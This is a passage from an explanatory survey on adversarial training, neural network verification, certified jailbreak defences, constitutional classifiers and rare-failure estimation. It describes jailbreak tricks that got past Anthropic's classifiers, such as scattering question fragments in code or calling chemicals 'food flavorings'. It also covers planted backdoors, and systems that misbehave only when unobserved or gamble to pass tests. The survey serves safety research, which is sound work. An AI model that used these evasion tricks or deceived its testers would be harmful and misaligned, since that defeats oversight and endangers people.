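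The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a related plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that resists adversarial pressure, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### An injury filter for stories

The research organisation Redwood Research tested the unrelaxed method, in which attackers must write actual inputs. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the test, explained the reasoning in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divides alignment into two main problems. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether an action was good, and the second is avoiding rare catastrophes. Redwood isolated the second problem by choosing a "catastrophe" that people can recognise.

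In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a system the task of adding one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury to any character. A language model wrote the sentences, and a separate classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. They defined a catastrophe as an injury that the classifier let through.

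They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction. Three rounds of attacks followed. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which produced 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on a dataset of the same size, replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

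| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary excerpts before any adversarial training, mainly because the team made it extremely cautious. It rejected anything it scored above about 0.2% for injury. This discarded about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but the story writer could try again, and human raters judged the filtered sentences to be almost as good as unfiltered ones. A one-sided standard like this can be much easier to meet, because the classifier is allowed to reject thousands of harmless sentences to avoid letting an injurious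 one through.

Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour. The conference abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that the time needed without the tool tripled, but the averages in the table show something closer to a doubling. The measurement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the final classifier. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the remaining failures were less blatant and more often involved implied or indirect injuries.

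One reader of the team's announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and thought a doubling was hardly a substantial gain in robustness. A team member replied that the team had also hoped for more and had made more progress on attack than on defence, and added that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a network of 304 million parameters. The team later called the tone of its announcement too positive.

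The experiment was small and the networks were weak by current standards, but the task was also much easier than preventing real catastrophes. People could recognise the failures, the system could always try again, and the classifier was not concealing its failures. If finding a failure takes 26 minutes under these conditions, searching for actual inputs that cause failures is unlikely to be enough on its own.

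### Attacking internal states

The most developed form of relaxed adversarial training today doesn't use written descriptions at all. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the numbers inside a network while it processes an ordinary input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part $f$, which turns an input into an internal state, and a later part $g$, which turns that state into an output. The objective is

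$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is almost the formula of Mądry and colleagues, except that the adversary adds its change $\delta_i$ to the internal state after $f$ instead of to the input, so the limit $\epsilon$ applies to the change in that state. The problem is relaxed because the adversary can create internal states that no real input can produce.

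Suppose one unit in a network is normally 0 but becomes 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the network behaves badly when the unit is above 0.8. An adversary that searches inputs would have to factor the number to find this failure. An adversary that can change internal states only has to add 0.9 to the unit, and training can then penalise the bad behaviour. But if it can change the unit by at most 0.5, it misses the failure too.

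It is difficult to decide how much the adversary should be allowed to change the network's internal states. With no limit, it can win against any network, for instance by changing the last layer's state until the network produces a forbidden word. Training against such an adversary would teach the network nothing useful. With a tight limit, real inputs may push the network into states that the adversary never tried. Casper and colleagues use these changes in training because they hope the network will then cope better with unusual inputs, not to protect it against people who can edit its internal states.

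They tested this by planting eight backdoors in an image classifier and then training it further on clean pictures that did not reveal the triggers. They compared training with adversarial changes to the pictures (ordinary adversarial training), adversarial changes to the classifier's internal states (latent training) and random changes to those states, and measured how well each method traded accuracy on ordinary pictures against robustness. Latent training always gave the best trade-offs. By their summary measure, it improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but by only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture.

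Casper and colleagues also used Redwood's injury data, with a classifier of the same design. Latent training beat training on adversarial changes to the word representations by only about 1%, both on Redwood's human-written attacks and on planted backdoors. So the large advantage in the image experiment didn't carry over to the task designed to represent rare catastrophes.

The most worrying result comes from a language model with planted backdoors. Under some settings, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made the model more responsive to its triggers when the training data didn't contain them. Relaxed adversarial training is meant to solve the problem of hidden triggers that nobody can produce, and these experiments show that it can make the problem worse.

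Sheshadri, Guo and Wu (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific goal. Casper and colleagues' adversary simply made good answers less likely. A targeted adversary tries to produce a particular kind of bad answer. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them, so it makes sense to look for internal changes that bring them back. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which describes the method alongside a newer defence, gives the objective as

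$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\delta}\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $y$ is a harmless answer to the prompt and $\tilde y$ a harmful one. The adversary raises the first loss and lowers the second, which makes the harmful answer more likely, and training does the reverse.

Work in 2026 has mostly made the method more efficient or applied it to new problems. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) searches for attacks on a stand-in model that keeps only the most important neurons, and reports a better balance between robustness and efficiency. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent training to stop models from leaking private information. The adversary may change the internal state at four depths in the network, and training makes a leak unlikely under the worst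 change the adversary finds. Other parts of the objective keep the model useful on harmless prompts and close to its original behaviour.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies latent training using only 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm. Earlier versions used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. The adversary changes the model's internal state to make it endorse a bad trait, and training teaches the model to give the right response anyway. The idea comes from the view of a model as a mixture of personas, which Wolf and colleagues used in their theorem about prompts. If a prompt works by bringing out a bad persona, training against that persona might prevent many harms at once, including ones that nobody listed.

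*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) suggests that the effect might last because internal states represent general concepts more abstractly than text does, so training on them may change more than a model's reaction to particular wordings. This is plausible, but a defence that works against a wide range of attacks can still be far from guaranteeing acceptable behaviour. The adversary in latent training uses the same kind of step-by-step search as earlier attacks, so it may miss the worst change within its limit, and real inputs may take the network beyond that limit.

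### Knowing that the standard has been met

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, but doubted that anyone could know it had. One missed failure is enough for a catastrophe, and an unsuccessful search looks the same whether there is nothing left to find or the adversary isn't good enough. Hubinger's scheme partly answers this. The overseer starts out uncertain, and the system passes only if the overseer understands it well enough to be confident, so an unsuccessful search doesn't count as proof of safety. The difficulty is then knowing whether the overseer's confidence is justified.

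Shah also objected that nobody can write down what we want from an AI system, so there is nothing precise to check it against. Requiring only acceptable behaviour helps, since a list of things that must never happen is shorter than a full account of what is good. But even the injury task needed a detailed definition, and labellers could mark an excerpt "Unsure". The team treated those cases as injuries, which had little downside for a story filter but might have a larger one for a system that runs a power grid.

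Christiano suggested using a slow, careful model of the overseer as the standard. Developers need it only while checking the system, so it can be much slower than the system itself. Shah replied that consulting it would still take a lot of computation, and that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training did. Christiano thought this might not be so if acceptable behaviour is easy to achieve and the main task is hard. Most of the network's capacity would then go into the task, and checking the easier property might add little computation. Shah agreed that the extra computation isn't inevitable. Neither had an example of a capable system for which it is small.

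Another reader worried that the penalty could make things worse. Training rewards a system for satisfying the overseer, so it might produce one that only appears acceptable, and its bad behaviour would be harder to detect. Hubinger's post describes a particularly bad version, in which the system learns to predict what the overseer will notice and misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught.

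Hubinger replied that the overseer's test only has to work until a system becomes deceptive. Before then, the danger is ordinary overfitting, where the system learns quirks of the test instead of the property behind it but isn't trying to defeat the test. Hubinger hoped to prevent deception by enforcing a simpler property that is easy to verify, such as myopia, which roughly means that the system doesn't plan for the longer term. This depends on starting early enough and on the simpler property ruling out deception.

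Christiano was more cautious about training on what the overseer finds. After many rounds, the only failures left may be ones that people can't understand. He therefore advised developers who aren't confident in their methods to treat any potential catastrophe they discover as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

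## Proofs that cover a bounded set of inputs

A certificate can settle what an unsuccessful search can't, because it is a checkable proof that a system has a stated property on every input in a set. For an image classifier $f$, the usual set contains all slightly changed versions of one picture $x$. The certificate shows that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes. No useful classifier could satisfy this for every picture $x$. A chain of small changes connects any picture to any other, so the classifier would have to give the same answer to all of them. Researchers therefore certify pictures one at a time and report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and for which they have a certificate.

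A perturbation set is small compared with the set of all pictures, but still far too large to test picture by picture, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once. If each pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale picture can change by up to 0.01, it has five possible brightness levels, which gives about 10<sup>6,990</sup> pictures.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

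$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

It answers "cat" if $y$ is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.3), $h_1$ is 0.8, $h_2$ is 0.2 and $y$ is 0.6.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, so $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. Then $h_1$ is between 0.6 and 1.0, and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.4. The output is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is "cat" for every allowed input.

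If the attacker can change each input by 0.2, the same calculation puts $h_1$ between 0.4 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.6. The lower bound on $y$ is now −0.2, so the method can't certify the answer, even though the true minimum is 0.2 and no attack exists. The bound combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.3, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.7. In effect, the method lets an adversary choose internal states that no input can produce, which is why Christiano sees verification as another way of relaxing the adversary's task.

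### Exact verification

Splitting the problem into cases removes this error. In the example, $h_1$ is always positive, so only $h_2$ needs splitting. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, then $y=2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $x_1$ is smaller, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.6, so the answer is "cat" in both cases.

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give about 10<sup>90</sup>. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it can't settle the question otherwise. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft.

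The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The best programs now combine splitting with bounds tighter than intervals.

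The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, the same program proved only 123 of 200 properties, even though each pixel could change by only one of the 255 brightness steps. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply internal values together.

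Verification programs can also be wrong. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but that benchmark is bad at exposing false proofs because it mostly leaves out pictures with known attacks. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers.

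Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for three networks trained this way. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel (of 255 steps) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
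| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under attack with changes of up to 8 steps. A new attack of the same size could lower that score. The certified figure, 35.49%, is less than half as high, but no future attack of that size can push accuracy below it.

### Randomised smoothing

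Exact verification has to follow every step of a network's computation, while randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. The developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, for normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, this answer stays the same for every picture within a straight-line distance of

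$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the chance that the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the chance of any other answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

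The proof works because moving the picture by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. The old and new clouds overlap, so the top answer's share of the vote can fall only gradually, to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. At $d=1.16$ this lower bound is 50%, so another answer could tie with the top answer.

In a 10,000-pixel picture, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.0116 in every pixel, or a change from black to white in any single pixel. This radius is slightly larger than the distance of 1.0 that the attack moved the cat picture. The linear cat classifier has a smaller radius. With this noise, its scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it labels only 84% of copies "cat", and the formula gives a radius of 0.5. This is exactly the distance at which an attacker can bring its score to zero.

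Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. Even if the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the developer can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. An unlucky sample could make the estimate too high and the certificate false, so a developer who certifies a million pictures at this confidence level should expect up to about a thousand false certificates. The method also requires a network that can recognise pictures through heavy noise, and must run it many times for each answer.

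### Certificates for language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a proof needs a set of inputs whose structure the proof can use.

One bounded set contains every version of a sentence that can be made by replacing words with synonyms. A sentence of 20 words with five choices for each has about 95 trillion versions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids listing them by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For each word, it takes the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the word's synonyms. A proof that covers every combination of points from these regions covers all 95 trillion sentences, along with many combinations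 that correspond to no text.

Researchers apply these proofs to single layers, because verifiers can't yet handle a full language model. For many sentences, it would be impossible anyway to prove that swapping in a synonym leaves the model's prediction unchanged, because the prediction does change. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changes its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when one word is replaced by a synonym.

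Full verification is possible for small classifiers that use a language model's embeddings. One competition benchmark contains two such networks, one for recognising medical questions and one for recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each query in the benchmark covers a box of embeddings around rephrased versions of a sentence. The verifier α,β-CROWN resolved all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, though a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the larger model that turns sentences into embeddings.

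Work on GPT-2 itself covers very small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check of whether the model's next word stays the same when its input embeddings change by up to 0.002. The check succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. It depends on a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates in their tests, so it isn't a strict proof. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives bounds for GPT-2's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The bounds are reasonably accurate for relative changes of up to 0.2% but mostly loose at 1%. Replacing one word with another usually changes an embedding by much more than these amounts.

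*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives exact proofs about how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks. The proofs apply to a specially constructed version of the model and a specified set of prompts, and the researchers recorded a failure outside that set.

### Certificates for filters and votes

Other methods put a procedure around the model, so they can cover changes to whole words. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence makes 21 versions of the input by erasing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens from the end, and runs a safety filter on each. One version is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt as harmful, no such addition can hide it.

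The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the set. If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> versions to check. More checks also lead to more harmless prompts being rejected, because one false alarm is enough to reject a prompt. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

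Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, adapt smoothing to prompts. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, hides randomly chosen tokens in each, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They tested it on the chat model Llama 3 8B. When each copy kept 70% of the tokens, they report that the certificates typically covered 8 changed tokens and the model scored 67.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When each copy kept only 10%, the certificates covered 28 tokens, but the score fell to 34.2%; guessing would give 25%.

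These certificates are larger than the proof supports. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, any one changed token appears in 70% of copies. A model that complied whenever it saw that token would lose the vote, so no certificate of this kind can cover even one change. Let $m$ be the difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, and $\rho$ the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof arrives at the first condition below, but the theorem states the second, which is much easier to meet:

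$$m>2(1-\rho),\qquad m>1-2\rho.$$

By the first condition, even a unanimous vote gives a certificate only if $\rho$ is above one half. With 10% of tokens kept, the certificate can cover about six changes in a 100-token prompt, not 28. Certifying against six changed tokens therefore requires a model that does little better than guessing on MMLU.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, by Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), has an even weaker guarantee. Their defence scrambles copies of a prompt, rewrites them into normal text and takes a vote on the model's responses. They prove that with 100 copies, the vote leads to a refusal at least 95% of the time if the model refuses each copy with at least 62% probability. But attackers try to lower that probability, and the theorem doesn't specify any set of prompts for which it stays high enough.

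Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify the subject of the output instead. For a customer-support bot, their method puts an upper bound on the probability that an attacker obtains text on an unrelated subject, and adds few refusals. This suits a bot with one narrow job, but doesn't help with a general assistant or with harmful answers on the permitted subject.

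### What a proof can specify

All these proofs start from a precisely stated property. For pictures, "the same class within this distance" is easy to state but doesn't always match what people want. Some of the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined no longer showed their original class, so a certificate would have guaranteed the wrong answer. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state rules about five inputs and five possible pieces of advice, but nobody has a comparable formula for "aligned" or "harmless".

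Certificates for prompts avoid this problem by starting from a prompt that people have already judged harmful. They show that the system will treat changed versions of the prompt as it treats the original, so they establish safety only if the system refuses the original.

To prove that a system has safe effects, a verifier also needs a description of the world. In another competition benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a drone controlled by a neural network is stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. But the benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the physics. The proofs are about that approximation, and a real drone in a gust of wind may behave differently.

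In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

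A powerful but opaque system could propose a plan or design a small controller, and a verifier could check that output instead of the huge network that produced it. This would avoid much of the difficulty of verifying language models directly.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that formal verification can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. One hoped-for application is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make a dangerous pathogen. The proof would need a model that predicts what any DNA sequence would do in a human body, and no such model exists. Supporters can reply that a world model may include a wide range of possibilities instead of one prediction, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when events leave that range. This seems plausible for a drone or a power grid, but much less so for an assistant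 that talks to millions of people, because the specification would have to cover the effects of what it tells them.

Of the three components, the verifier has made the clearest progress by 2026. AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers had Claude Code write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months, and it finished second in the competition with no incorrect answers. But better verifiers don't supply the missing world model or specification. The successful proofs of 2026 cover narrow systems such as drone controllers and image classifiers, and a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system is still a proposal.

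### Limits on the attacker

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers take a more modest approach, which assumes a limit on the attacker's effort instead of on the inputs. They are filters around a language model that aim to stop universal jailbreaks on a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test is whether skilled people can find such a jailbreak with a given amount of effort. Focusing on universal jailbreaks makes sense if building a weapon requires detailed answers to many questions, because a jailbreak that works only once is then much less useful.

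*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which has one classifier for prompts and another for the model's answers. Both learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

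Attackers also found ways around the two classifiers. They could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, or have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so neither could easily detect the trick. The successor therefore checks the answer together with the prompt. A later version reduces computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

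Anthropic paid people to attack each version and try to get answers to eight target questions. In the table, a high-risk failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
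| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The failure rate halved, but the numbers are small. A second system no better than the first would still have had about a one in five chance of two or fewer failures. The final version adds a classifier that needs little compute and uses the model's internal activity as input. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

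These are good results for a practical defence, but they aren't a certificate, because no proof covers untried prompts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the zero in the table depended on who was attacking and how.

The success of an attack on an image generator can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked three versions of a model that developers had edited to stop it producing sexual images. The success rate was 0% for all three with 100 attempts per attack, but reached 8%, 60% and 65% with 10,000 and was still rising.

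Anthropic's defence has a further advantage that such success rates don't measure, because disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise. But the gap between the last two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

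## Bounding the chance of failure and letting the system decline

Anthropic's results for its classifiers are failure rates under attack, and a failure rate may be the most anyone can establish for a general-purpose system. A developer without a proof that covers every input can still try to show that failures are very unlikely, or let the system decline inputs it might get wrong.

### What clean tests show

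Suppose a system behaves acceptably in $n$ tests and people then use it $m$ times. Let $p$ be its chance of behaving acceptably on any one run, and suppose that before testing, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives $p$ the density $(n+1)p^n$, most of which lies close to 1. The chance of at least one failure in $m$ uses is then

$$1-\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp \;=\; 1-\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}\;=\;\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

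After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses, about 50% over a million, and 99.9% over a billion. Popular language models answer billions of queries a day.

If a catastrophe takes two failures rather than one, its chance over 10,000 uses is roughly the square of the chance of a single failure, or about one in 10,000.

The uniform prior is an arbitrary choice, since it gives equal weight to a system that fails half the time and one that almost never fails. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes $p$ is the same in tests and in use. An attacker who finds the one bad prompt in a billion can send it a thousand times. If a deceptive system can tell tests from use, its passing a million tests is no evidence about its later behaviour.

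A deceptive system that can't tell tests from real use could still gamble by misbehaving at random, with probability $1-p$ per run. Its chance of passing all $n$ tests and then misbehaving at least once in $m$ uses is $p^n(1-p^m)$, which is highest when $p^m=n/(m+n)$. At that value of $p$, a system that passes the tests misbehaves in use with probability $m/(m+n)$, almost exactly the value from the uniform prior. With a million tests and a million uses, it has an even chance of passing and, if it passes, an even chance of misbehaving later.

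### Failures too rare to sample

Testing on $n$ random inputs can't measure a failure rate far below one in $n$, because there will usually be no failures to count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that can. They studied very small language models, with one, two and four layers, on random inputs from eight precisely specified distributions. They counted an output as a failure if the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through the models, which is feasible only because the models are so small.

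One of their two approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output, samples them more often, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which appears independently with probability one in 10,000. The true failure rate is 10<sup>−8</sup>. If the tester makes each word appear one time in ten, one sample in 100 triggers the failure. Each of those samples was a million times less likely under the original distribution, so it is weighted by 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the estimate is 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>. A few thousand samples are enough if the search finds the two words.

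The other approach, activation extrapolation, collects the network's internal states on ordinary inputs and estimates how often a state would be extreme enough to produce the rare output. It therefore doesn't need an input that causes the failure. In the best-known version, the tester splits each state into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand real states give a million artificial ones. This treats the two parts as independent, although the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

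Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation and that both beat ordinary sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be known in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

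Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. Let $s$ be the margin by which the target token's score exceeds that of every other token, so the failure happens when $s$ reaches 0. With rising thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The method splits a chance of one in 100 million into eight successive stages, each with a chance of one in ten, which is easy to measure. At each stage it discards the internal states below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, keeping them close to states that the network would plausibly reach.

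This method had less overall bias than the earlier ones, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some were severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older extrapolation method performed better. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the older method, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster.

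These results all concern a single token in models with at most four layers. A real catastrophe is much harder to define than "the next token is a colon", and nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that a chatbot will receive. Parulekar and Liu describe work closer to practice, in which Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. They steer the model's internal activity towards harm and then correct the estimate for the steering.

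Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model to minimise its estimated probability of failure, which they describe as a generalisation of adversarial training. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this has the same weakness as adversarial training, because the estimate will be zero for a system that fails only when given the factors of RSA-2048 if the search can't find them. Extrapolation, like Christiano's pseudo-inputs, has the advantage of not having to produce the input that causes the failure.

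### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour without sampling. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift in 2025 to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC's researchers conjecture that for any kind of network, some method that reasons from the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling can. They call this the matching sampling principle.

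The simplest case is a single unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows the standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating the average from ten thousand random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each successive layer. It describes each distribution by its means, covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

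For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, they proved that the method reaches error $\varepsilon$, when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used the more common kind of unit in the example above. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

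The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result part of the "base case" and explains that training can make specific higher-order departures important, so the method would need guidance about which ones to track. Depth is also a problem, since the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. ARC has since announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks of that depth.

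The cryptographic results on hidden backdoors suggest that in the worst case no such method can work from the finished weights alone. ARC proposes instead to watch the whole of training and record each new structure as it forms. In an overview of ARC's plans, one of its researchers admits that this part contains many half-baked ideas and that the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The research is promising, but nobody has yet solved the problem for even a small trained network.

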